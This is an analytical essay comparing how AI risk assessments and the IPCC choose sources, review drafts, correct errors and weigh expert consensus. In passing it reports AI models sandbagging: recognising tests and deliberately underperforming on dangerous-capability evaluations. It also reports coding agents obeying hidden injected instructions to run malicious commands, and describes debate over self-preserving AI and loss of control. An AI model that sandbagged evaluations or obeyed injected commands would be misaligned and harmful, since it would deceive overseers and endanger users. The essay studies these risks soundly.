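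References in summaries would make errors easier to catch. The body of the International Report has a numbered reference for nearly every finding, but the executive summary and the key information boxes have none. A journalist who wants to check the 77% has to find the right section, notice that the wording is different there and then follow two references. If the executive summary had the same reference numbers, the journalist could go straight to DARPA's page. Before publication, a checker should compare each summary sentence with both the body and the original study, since the body can also be wrong.

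Corrections also need to be easy to trace. DARPA's editor's note gives the old and new totals and explains that the number of flaws found did not change, so anyone can recalculate the result. But the note has no date, so readers can't tell whether the correct total was available before the International Report's evidence cutoff in December 2025. In DARPA's own podcast, the hosts still give the old total of 70 planted flaws.

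## How do AI assessments compare with the IPCC?

A second reader could have caught the errors in the 2026 International Report's summaries by checking them against the original sources. The IPCC has had much longer to develop procedures for this. It appoints people to check how authors deal with reviewers' comments, publishes the comments and replies, and has a protocol for correcting mistakes. It also lets governments go through the summary line by line, which neither the International Report nor the UN Panel does. People who design AI assessments disagree about which of these features to copy.

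### From outline to final draft

The IPCC (2013) sets out its procedures in an appendix to its governing principles. A report begins with a scoping meeting, where participants draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. They therefore influence what the report will cover before anyone has chosen its authors. Bengio, by contrast, settles the scope of the International Report himself, and he could drop copyright and bias from the 2026 edition without a vote.

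Governments and the observer organisations admitted to IPCC meetings nominate authors for IPCC reports. The elected bureau of each working group chooses from the nominees and can add other experts known for their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience.

IPCC authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. They have to identify differing views that have significant scientific support and give the arguments for them. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to review this draft. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft, and each government sends a single set of comments. Finally, governments alone send written comments on the summary.

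Each IPCC chapter normally has two to four review editors, who may not write or review the chapter they oversee. They make sure the authors consider every substantive comment and the text reflects genuine controversies. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies online when the report is finished, so a critic can see why the authors rejected an objection. Readers of the interim International Report can see Ciarán Seoighe's complaint that its tone was too negative, but they can't see what the writers thought of it.

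IPCC assessments take a lot of people and time. According to the IPCC, 1,891 experts and 47 governments reviewed the first working group's part of the sixth assessment, which covers the physical science of climate change. They made 78,007 comments, about 31 for every page of the finished report. The IPCC counts 234 authors, but 36 of them were review editors, so 198 people had the main responsibility for the writing.

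The figures for the whole cycle come from two summaries by a German climate research centre, GERICS's *IPCC AR6 made easy* and a German-language version, GERICS (2023):

| Part of the sixth assessment | Authors | Review comments | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 234 | 78,007 | August 2021 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 270 | 56,641 | February 2022 |
| Mitigation | 278 | 59,212 | April 2022 |
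| Synthesis report | 93 | – | March 2023 |

Governments and observers had until October 2017 to nominate authors for the first of these reports, and the bureaus chose them in January 2018. The report came out three and a half years after that, and the synthesis more than five years after.

### Line by line

The co-chairs of each IPCC working group are responsible for drafting its summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet the authors and discuss every line until they agree on it. The chapters get a lighter endorsement, called acceptance, without line-by-line discussion, and the IPCC labels them "not approved in detail".

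People often describe the authors as having a veto at these meetings. In a fact sheet on approval, the IPCC (2024) explains that their participation keeps changes scientifically robust and consistent with the underlying report. The procedures are less explicit, but they require consultation with the authors and define approval as a sign that the summary is consistent with the chapters. An author who can show that a proposed sentence contradicts a chapter therefore has grounds under the procedures to oppose it.

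This protects the summary better against false statements than against vague ones. If a chapter supports "emissions must fall by half", a delegate who proposes "emissions must fall substantially" hasn't contradicted it. Delegates can also press to remove a true but inconvenient sentence. Once the summary is approved, authors may edit an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary, though they have to list the changes.

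The meetings can be exhausting. About 300 delegates spent eleven days negotiating the physical science summary online in 2021, according to *IPCC Assessment of Climate Change Science Finds Many Changes Are Irreversible* from IISD, a Canadian think tank that follows environmental negotiations. The March 2023 session on the synthesis report finished 49 hours late, and IISD noted concerns about a "lack of inclusivity". Small delegations probably find it harder to stay for two extra days.

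Accounts differ on how much politics affected the text at that session. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the US, China and Saudi Arabia, had succeeded in weakening the message. It relied on IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only media outlet allowed to observe, but IISD wrote that no single delegation had dominated. Both could be true, since several countries can each soften a few sentences without any of them controlling the meeting.

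The main argument for tolerating the approval process is that it gives governments a text they helped to make. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) calls governments' endorsement a key element of the IPCC's perceived success, and notes that approving the summaries makes member states active participants in the assessment. The summary is also the part that people use. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how its short statements are meant for use in the media, ministers' speeches and climate negotiations. A minister will find it awkward to dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegates accepted. The US, by contrast, could decline to back the 2026 International Report without having to say which sentence it objected to.

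### The glacier mistake

Thousands of reviewers can still miss an error. A chapter of the IPCC's 2007 assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date was badly wrong. It came from a report by the conservation group WWF, not from peer-reviewed research. Line-by-line approval didn't catch the error because it covers only the summary for policymakers, and the claim was in a chapter. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, and later that year the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures.

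In November 2011 the IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures in response to the review. Under the current rules, authors who want to use a report from a government, company or campaign group have to check its quality themselves. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs and social media are never acceptable. These rules would not have banned the WWF report, but they make clear that the authors who cited it were responsible for checking it.

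The IPCC also adopted a protocol for handling errors in May 2011. Anyone can report a suspected error to the secretariat, which passes it to the current co-chairs of the working group. If they or their bureau think it needs action, they consult the chapter's authors. When the authors agree they made a mistake, they write a correction or get help from outside experts. When they disagree, other experts examine the claim, and if necessary the IPCC's chair appoints an independent committee of at least three people who had no part in the report. If people still can't agree on a correction, the IPCC can publish a "contested erratum" saying the issue is unresolved.

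The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, not new evidence or differences of opinion. Under such a rule, the International Report's claim that one AI agent found 77% of the flaws in DARPA's contest would qualify for correction, because the report's own sources contradicted it. The half-hour time horizon in the same edition would not, because it was reasonable when written and only later went out of date.

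It is hard to know how well the IPCC's correction protocol would work for another error as embarrassing as the one about glaciers. Some of its steps allow two months each, so a disputed correction could take much of a year. That is tolerable for a document that governments use for five years or more. An AI assessment would need a faster process, because the next edition might otherwise come out before the correction.

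### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts to the panel for three-year terms. The US, China and Germany each have two nationals on the panel, and 34 other countries have one each. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. They elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

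The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, just over 17 weeks later. The IPCC normally spends about 16 weeks on its first two rounds of review alone. The Panel reports holding a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Staff of the United Nations University helped with drafting but took their instructions on content from the Panel. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or help in kind.

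The report has a section on each of seven domains. Some of the main findings are:

- **AI science and its future:** Capabilities are improving quickly, and perhaps faster than before. Evaluation methods aren't keeping up.
- **Science, health, education and agriculture:** AI built for one task is already producing measurable benefits, but mostly where people and institutions are ready to use it. In India, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, working with an existing network that provided follow-up care.
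- **The economy:** Productivity gains depend on investment in skills, data and reorganisation. Young American workers in occupations exposed to AI have seen relative employment fall by about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect.
- **Security, systems and the environment:** AI agents can carry out attacks and can also be the target. Hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.
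- **Human rights, information and democracy:** False claims by persuasive AI models can be as convincing as true ones.
- **Culture, autonomy and child safety:** AI serves only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages well. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis".
- **Management and governance:** More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to voluntary commitments, but their users rarely measure whether they work.

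The UN Panel covers much more than the 2026 International Report, including the bias, privacy and environmental questions that Bengio and colleagues left to others. It also gives more attention to countries that use AI without building it. The US has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. But the General Assembly restricted the Panel to non-military matters, which excludes autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks.

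UN officials used the report to call for action. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres drew "a single lesson" from it, that governments and people will have less say the longer AI advances without shared rules. He told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the realities the report describes were now "independently verified" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, press release, 2026). That is an overstatement, because the Panel gathered existing research and did not repeat the experiments.

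The Panel's members were due to present the findings to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly requires the Panel to present an annual report to the Dialogue, though governments can discuss the text there only after the Panel has finished it. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and Mila expects the next annual report to inform a second Dialogue in New York that May.

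The Panel also publishes thematic briefs between its annual reports. The September brief covered loss of control, and a later one covered helping countries build AI capacity. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the later brief's finding that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models.

### How the Panel handles evidence and doubt

The *Preliminary Report* has 386 references but no stated rules for choosing them. Many are journal articles. Others are preprints, company announcements and news stories, and a few are posts on Habr, a Russian technology site where Sberbank and Yandex announced new models. The IPCC's rules would exclude the blog posts and most of the news. This hardly matters when a company's announcement is used only to show that it released a model. It matters more when the company describes how capable or dangerous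 its model is. Bengio and colleagues mark such sources with an asterisk, but the Panel does not.

The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also lists the 2026 International Report twice in its references, under different numbers. It cites the International Report for the evidence dilemma, the weakness of current governance and the claim that safety assurance largely depends on developers' goodwill. On these points the Panel's report partly repeats the International Report, and Bengio helped to lead both.

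The Panel has no scale for confidence or likelihood. Its best account of uncertainty is in the section on economics, which sets out very different forecasts. One puts AI's contribution to productivity below 1% over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel also describes a survey of economists, AI researchers and others, who disagreed mostly about what would happen within each scenario for AI progress, including how the labour market would absorb the technology. The International Report's section on loss of control doesn't break down disagreement this precisely.

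Even here, the main text and a footnote describe the survey's median of 1.2% a year inconsistently. The main text gives it as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but the footnote gives it as total productivity growth, which would include growth from everything else that makes workers more productive.

The executive summary has the same kind of problem as the International Report's. According to the summary, automated laboratories have made materials discovery ten times faster, but the body reports a tenfold increase in data throughput, which does not necessarily speed up discovery by the same amount. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body gives a figure of roughly 60%, measured from 1940 and for the United States only.

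The Panel says that its report represents "a broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The report has no dissent notes, so readers can't tell which points a member might have rejected. It also contains less about disagreement outside the Panel than one might expect, given the Panel's mandate to document it. For example, the Panel writes that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more autonomy, but doesn't describe the experts who think loss of control is implausible.

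Salvaggio argues that the Panel's definition of AI continues a trend in official definitions since 2019 of making developers less prominent. He points out that the Panel itself attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", which people make. With an IPCC-style record of comments, readers could find out whether a member raised this and lost the argument or whether nobody noticed.

The brief on loss of control handled uncertainty more carefully. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in its announcement that the brief separates what the Hugging Face incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. The announcement also included a less restrained claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".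 The Panel published the brief within months of the incident, faster than the IPCC could have, but as an advance unedited version with less checking than the IPCC would accept.

The Panel's mandate, like the IPCC's, is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it doesn't always manage this. The *Preliminary Report* calls for legal incentives to make companies develop safer systems, and says the most urgent change required in governance is a shift from regulating content to regulating the design of systems. It also recommends more sustained discussions between companies, governments and scientists, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them. That may be a good idea, but the Panel is itself a UN body and so has some interest in recommending it.

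### The three processes compared

| | IPCC | International Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of authors | Governments, observers and others nominate; elected bureaus choose | The chair chooses the writers | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts, who are responsible for the text |
| Admissible sources | Peer-reviewed work first; other reports after checks; no blogs | "High-quality" sources, with or without peer review | No stated rule; cites journals, preprints, companies and news |
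| Role of governments | Agree the scope, review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment but don't approve | Set the mandate and appoint members; don't approve the text |
| Review record | Publishes drafts, comments and replies | Names reviewers; doesn't publish their comments and the replies | Describes no outside review of the *Preliminary Report* |
| Dissent | Authors record valid minority views; review editors have remaining differences described in an annex | The 2024 procedures let advisory panel members add objections | A general disclaimer, with no individual notes |
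| Correction of errors | A formal protocol, with independent review if necessary | Later editions and updates; apparently no public protocol | Promises continuing updates; apparently no public protocol |
| Length of cycle | Typically five to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with thematic briefs |

The UN Panel is a few months old, and its members call their first report the start of a wider consultation with outside experts. The comparison may change after the 2027 report.

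### Should governments approve the text?

The design of the UN Panel followed a debate about whether AI needed its own IPCC. In August 2024, after a workshop organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single process could do everything, and proposed two reports. Including more countries makes a report slower, relying on peer review leaves out companies' latest data, and letting governments edit the findings may weaken them.

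The UN would produce one report with its member states, much as the IPCC does. This report could take several years and cover both the risks and benefits of AI. Independent scientists would write a second report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the second report's list of questions but would have little say in the answers. The two organisations could share advisers and hold joint events, and the UN might formally request the independent report as an input to its own.

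Pouget and colleagues also considered a model, used by a UN committee on radiation, in which the UN appoints scientists, and governments comment on their drafts without approving them. They thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries. They also warned that a purely scientist-led report at the UN could end up with weaker content on AI risks while missing the political benefits of the UN's wide membership.

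The UN chose something close to the model they had warned about. There are now two reports, as they had hoped, each covering roughly the subjects they suggested. But scientists have the final word on both, and nobody is producing a report that governments negotiate and would then find hard to disown.

A later proposal from Oxford tried to give governments some power without letting one of them hold up the text. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government. The experts would write an annual report and send it to a council of 40 member states. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus and could fall back on a two-thirds vote. (Robert Trager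 was also a core contributor to the two-track proposal.)

If all 40 states voted, 27 would have to support an amendment. A single government could no longer delay a sentence for days, as it can when everyone has to agree. But 27 governments could "overrule" the scientists, as Morse and colleagues put it. In the IPCC, a majority of governments can't legitimately insert a claim that the chapters contradict. The Oxford plan makes the experts' text the default and requires a large majority to change it, but it doesn't clearly prevent that majority from getting the science wrong. The same threshold would let 14 states block approval of the report.

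The plan would work better if amendments also had to be consistent with the experts' underlying assessments. Governments could then choose what to emphasise, and the experts could object to a sentence without having to win a vote. The footnotes are a better idea than the amendments because they would show which governments disagreed and with what. The American absence in 2026 did not provide that information.

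In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance these needs.

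There are good reasons to lean towards independent assessments for the most disputed risks. Pouget and colleagues argue that independent writers can move faster, deal with companies more easily and discuss forecasts that governments might politicise. The IPCC's safeguard against bad amendments would also be weaker for these risks. IPCC authors can resist such amendments by citing a chapter full of measurements, whereas an author defending a sentence about loss of control would often have only a few laboratory studies to cite. Experts would also often be divided, and their disagreement is consistent with almost any wording a government might prefer.

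The case for involving governments is stronger on subjects such as languages, jobs and access to computing power. Officials often know things about their own countries that the published research leaves out, because, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes, most of the evidence comes from rich, English-speaking places. Governments would also have to pay for any remedy.

Neither argument is a reason to keep the review record secret. An AI assessment could publish reviewers' comments and the writers' replies without giving anyone a vote. This would take staff time, and some reviewers might be less frank, especially those from companies. But it would let readers check whether governments and companies had influenced the text. Currently, readers have to trust that they didn't.

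### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Much of the evidence on climate comes from weather stations, satellites and research institutes, many of them publicly funded. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Much of the evidence about these models therefore comes from what their developers choose to share.

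Under the IPCC's rules, reviewers can request a copy of any unpublished source an author wants to use, and the secretariat keeps a copy in case somebody later reports an error. An AI company would probably refuse to share its internal test results on those terms, partly for commercial reasons and partly because details of a dangerous capability might help someone misuse it. An AI assessment with the same rule would therefore lose some of its most important evidence.

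Pouget and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, which could collect confidential data from several companies and remove the sensitive parts before passing it on. Government AI safety institutes might play this role. This would be better than relying on what each company publishes, but readers would still have to trust the intermediary's account of data they couldn't see. Companies would also need a reason to supply unflattering results, such as a legal duty to report them.

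AI also changes too quickly for the IPCC's timetable. The IPCC published its physical science report about 42 months after choosing the authors. At the rate given in the 2026 International Report, the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete would double six times in that period. An AI assessment begun when the best systems could complete a one-hour task would come out when the best systems could complete a 64-hour task.

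Many findings about AI, like the half-hour time horizon, go out of date when a new model appears. The IPCC's reports also miss the latest research, and the climate changes too, but a new power station doesn't change how carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere. Some findings about AI will last longer, such as the finding that people tend to trust fluent text too much, and these could go through a slower and more thorough review than the latest test scores.

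Measurements are less settled in AI than in climate science. Climate scientists can compare this year's temperatures with those of a century ago because they know how to correct for changes in instruments. AI researchers often have to replace their tests. In the *Preliminary Report*, the best score on FrontierMath rises from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, which leaves little room to measure further progress. A model may also have seen the answers to a test during training.

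Unlike the glaciers that climate scientists study, AI systems can respond to being measured. The UN Panel describes models that recognise when someone is testing them, and warns that they could deliberately perform worse on tests of dangerous capabilities.

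## When is agreement among experts good evidence?

Good procedures help, but a panel of good scientists can still agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In the 1950s, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group of geneticists how much radiation people could safely receive. Their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than a thousand, yet their report claimed "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (Stegenga, 2014) reports that the chair, who was not a geneticist, had encouraged them to convey certainty to the public. The philosopher Boaz Miller adds, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, that the geneticists feared physicists would claim the subject if the geneticists looked divided, and that they doubted the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

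### Tests for a consensus

Miller's argument is meant for people who can't check a claim themselves. They see that experts agree and have to ask why. If the best explanation is that the experts know the answer, their agreement is a reason to believe it. But they may also have been lucky, shared a bias or put on a show of unity. Miller gives three conditions that make these other explanations less likely:

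- **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their key terms and accept the same rules of evidence. At a 1994 UN conference on population, delegates agreed on a text partly because each could interpret phrases such as "reproductive rights" in their own way, which doesn't meet this condition.
- **Varied lines of evidence.** Different methods all seem to give the same answer. If several types of microscope show the same pattern, it probably isn't a quirk of one instrument.
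- **Social diversity.** The experts have different backgrounds, interests and sources of money. Miller imagines many kinds of study finding that passive smoking is harmless, followed by the discovery that tobacco companies had paid for all of them.

Each condition is a matter of degree. A claim that does not meet them can still be true, but expert agreement then adds no evidence beyond the arguments for the claim.

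Separate pressures can also push people towards the same mistake. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, researchers agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. An influential paper had seemed to rule out bacteria, and standard physiology suggested that they couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies could earn more from antacids that patients took for years than from a single course of antibiotics.

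Stegenga's criteria for how well a meeting of experts handles evidence are that it should consider all the available evidence (inclusivity), judge it on several relevant qualities (evidential complexity) and narrow the range of opinion (constraint). In 2006, the Public Health Agency of Canada brought together virologists, doctors, epidemiologists and occupational health experts to settle whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air. They spent two days on the evidence, including mathematical models and accounts of outbreaks on aeroplanes, but didn't agree. Similar meetings in the US, the UK and the World Health Organization also failed to agree. Stegenga concludes that the Canadian meeting satisfied the first two criteria but not the third. Constraint is worth little by itself, since a meeting could also achieve it arbitrarily, for example by adopting its oldest member's opinion.

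### How the AI documents do

The table applies Miller's three conditions and Stegenga's third criterion to the main documents on AI risk. The judgements are rough because most organisers published little about how people reached agreement.

| Document | Shared standards | Varied evidence | Social diversity | Narrowed opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Weak: signatories had different dangers and remedies in mind | Twelve works in a footnote, which signatories didn't assess together | Wide | No |
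| Extinction statement, 2023 | Weak: no common estimate, date or mechanism | None presented | Wide, including heads of AI companies | No |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Weak: some read it as a ban, others as a moratorium | None presented | Very wide, far beyond experts | No |
| *Managing AI Risks*, 2023 | Fairly strong among the authors | Several kinds, chosen by the authors | Limited: the authors chose one another | Unclear: they may have agreed already |
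| AI Impacts surveys | Weak: answers changed with the wording | Unknown: respondents gave numbers, mostly without reasons | Wide within technical AI research | No: respondents didn't confer |
| Singapore Consensus | Fairly strong on what to research | Drew on many earlier research agendas | People from 13 countries in 2026 | Partly: adding items was easier than removing them |
| International Report, 2026 | Strong on current systems, weak on future ones | Strong on current systems, thin on loss of control | Wide, though companies supplied much of the evidence | On some findings |
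| UN Panel's *Preliminary Report*, 2026 | Hard to judge without dissent notes | Wide, with no stated rule for choosing sources | 40 members from 37 countries | Unclear |

The open letters have the most diverse signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, for example, signed the same statement on superintelligence. But this diversity is useful as evidence only if the signatories have examined the claim, and signing doesn't require that. Their agreement may still matter a great deal politically.

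Surveys have another weakness. Miller describes the philosopher Steve Fuller's argument that agreement among poll respondents is "accidental", because each of them reaches it alone and the pollsters don't check that they all understood the question in the same way. In the AI Impacts surveys, for example, respondents expected machines to take over every task decades before they took over every occupation, so people who gave the same answer to either question might not have held the same view.

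The International Report shows why it is better to apply Miller's three conditions to individual claims than to whole documents. Its judgement that the AI systems of 2025 couldn't escape human control does well on all three. Researchers could test those systems in several ways, and people who disagree about the future accepted the result. Its section on future loss of control covers a lot of evidence but, much like the influenza meeting, doesn't narrow opinion. Bengio and colleagues say so openly, which is far better than what the geneticists did.

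### A hundred names, three opinions

Counting signatories, as organisers like to do, overstates the evidence when the signatories share sources, training or friends. Miller discusses an extreme case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which everyone in a group blindly follows a guru. Their agreement is no better evidence than the guru's opinion alone. Most experts think for themselves to some extent, so we need a way to weigh agreement that is only partly independent.

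Suppose that $n$ experts each estimate a quantity, and that each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two of them is $r$. The variance of the experts' average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

If the experts were independent, the average of $m$ of them would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the real group:

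$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 divided by 30.7, or about 3. Adding more names hardly helps:

| Number of experts | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

However large a group is, it never counts as more than $1/r$ independent experts, which is 3.33 when the correlation $r$ is 0.3. It would be much more useful to add people who make different mistakes. Two groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them, count as 5.4 independent experts, while a single group of a million counts as about 3.3.

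The model assumes that all experts are equally reliable and every pair is equally correlated, and it leaves out any constant bias that affects everyone. It also applies to numerical estimates, whereas a signature shows only that the signer found a sentence acceptable. Most importantly, $r$ is the correlation between people's errors, not between their opinions. Mathematicians, for example, agree almost perfectly about simple sums because they are right. Measuring $r$ requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for extinction, so the value of 0.3 is only an illustration.

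The formula also makes discussion look worse than it is. Miller objects to Goldman's emphasis on independence because people who criticise each other's reasoning, or divide up the work, often reach better conclusions than they would alone. If discussion raised the correlation from 0 to 0.3 but halved everyone's typical error, the average of a ten-person panel would become slightly more accurate. With 100 people, the typical error of the average would nearly triple, because larger groups gain more from averaging independent errors. Real experts are never fully independent even before discussion, so the loss would usually be smaller.

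### One chair, two assessments

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so readers should not count their agreement as two separate findings. If the errors in the two had a correlation of 0.8, together they would provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent reports. The 0.8 is also invented, but some overlap is certain because the Panel cites the International Report.

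Replacing Bengio on one of them wouldn't make them independent, because any two teams would read much of the same research, and a lot of it comes from the same few companies. The Panel also has 39 other members, many of whom know more than he does about subjects such as languages or labour markets. His double role matters most where the evidence is thin and the writers have to use their judgement, as with loss of control.

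By Goldman's test, as Miller explains it, a second person's agreement counts only to the extent that the person would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Bengio has publicly worried about loss of control for years and would probably support a warning about it whether or not it were true, so his second warning adds little to his first. In February 2026, the report he chairs concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, which was more informative because it went against his known concerns.

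Most of the people who planned the first edition of the Singapore Consensus had already co-written *Managing AI Risks*, so similar priorities in the two documents are weak evidence that the wider field shares them.

### Does consensus leave out the worst outcomes?

Critics often say that consensus documents understate extreme risks. Suppose a panel on sea level agrees that warmer oceans will add 30 to 50 centimetres, but its members disagree about melting ice sheets, which might add nothing or a metre. If the panel publishes only what everyone accepts, its range will be 30 to 50 centimetres, and readers will take 50 as the worst case even if nobody on the panel does.

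Even if everyone in this example is honest, the most cautious member effectively decides what goes in, and readers treat whatever is missing as zero. Political approval can add to the problem. The United Nations University brief on scientific panels notes that governments may influence what the IPCC's summaries emphasise or soften, and that institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged open communication about risks. In AI, David Krueger testified that researchers once feared for their jobs if they mentioned extinction, which suggests that some kept quiet about their concerns.

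The International Report is less open to this criticism than the IPCC's reports because governments don't approve its text and it discusses loss of control at length despite the disagreement. But it doesn't give a range of estimates for how bad things could get.

### Do a few connected people choose the questions?

The opposite charge is that AI safety documents overstate extreme risks because a small, close community decides what everyone else discusses. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities, which they say reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.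 For example, a student might join a reading group, find a career through a forum and end up at an AI company, still reading the same forums.

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, helped the community grow by paying for many of its organisations and projects. The fund collapsed with his company that year, but the community survived, and its members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues think anyone evaluating the community's claims has to understand its culture.

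Others have similar concerns. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but may have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats Ahmed and colleagues' warning about a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It notes that they offer no standards for better research and proposes some, such as publishing research materials so that outsiders can challenge the results.

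There are good replies to the charge. A community's origins don't show that its claims are false, and its critics have communities and funders too. The worry about AI is also older than the community, though the community probably did a lot to bring it money and attention. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people.

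Surveys give some idea of how far the community's influence goes. When University College London asked AI researchers about their biggest worry, few named existential risk. But when AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or similar disempowerment, even respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median probability of 5%. The choice of question evidently has a large effect on how prominent extinction looks, but it is hard to argue that the community also supplied those respondents' answers.

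A small group can get loss of control onto the agenda of an assessment, and cautious drafting can then make the same assessment understate how likely the group's members think loss of control is.

### Tools or agents?

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement. The beliefs of his 111 respondents, mostly academics, tended to cluster into two sets. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and others overstate the catastrophic risks. In the second, AI is an agent that people may be unable to control, and advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

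If Field is right, AI experts don't meet Miller's first condition, because they don't share a basic picture of what AI is. They can still agree on individual statements. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. This suggests that the two camps overlap more than Field's labels imply. He found correlations between statements, which don't show that most people belong firmly to one side.

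Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it; 37% knew at least a little about it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in this belief.

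The causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. At most a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study. These researchers scored high on both familiarity and concern, so a few people may have produced part of the correlation between them.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed respondents' minds. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, we might have expected a larger effect.

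The survey does not establish who the relevant experts are. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but many have read little about how those systems might cause a catastrophe. Safety researchers have read more about this, but those surveyed were somewhat less familiar with the harder machine-learning concepts. People who expect a catastrophe are also more likely to go into safety research. About 10% of the people contacted replied, so the percentages are rough estimates.

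### Experts expected too little

Forecasts of AI progress offer a rare chance to compare what experts expected with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies, who had the most obvious reason to exaggerate, overestimated it only slightly.

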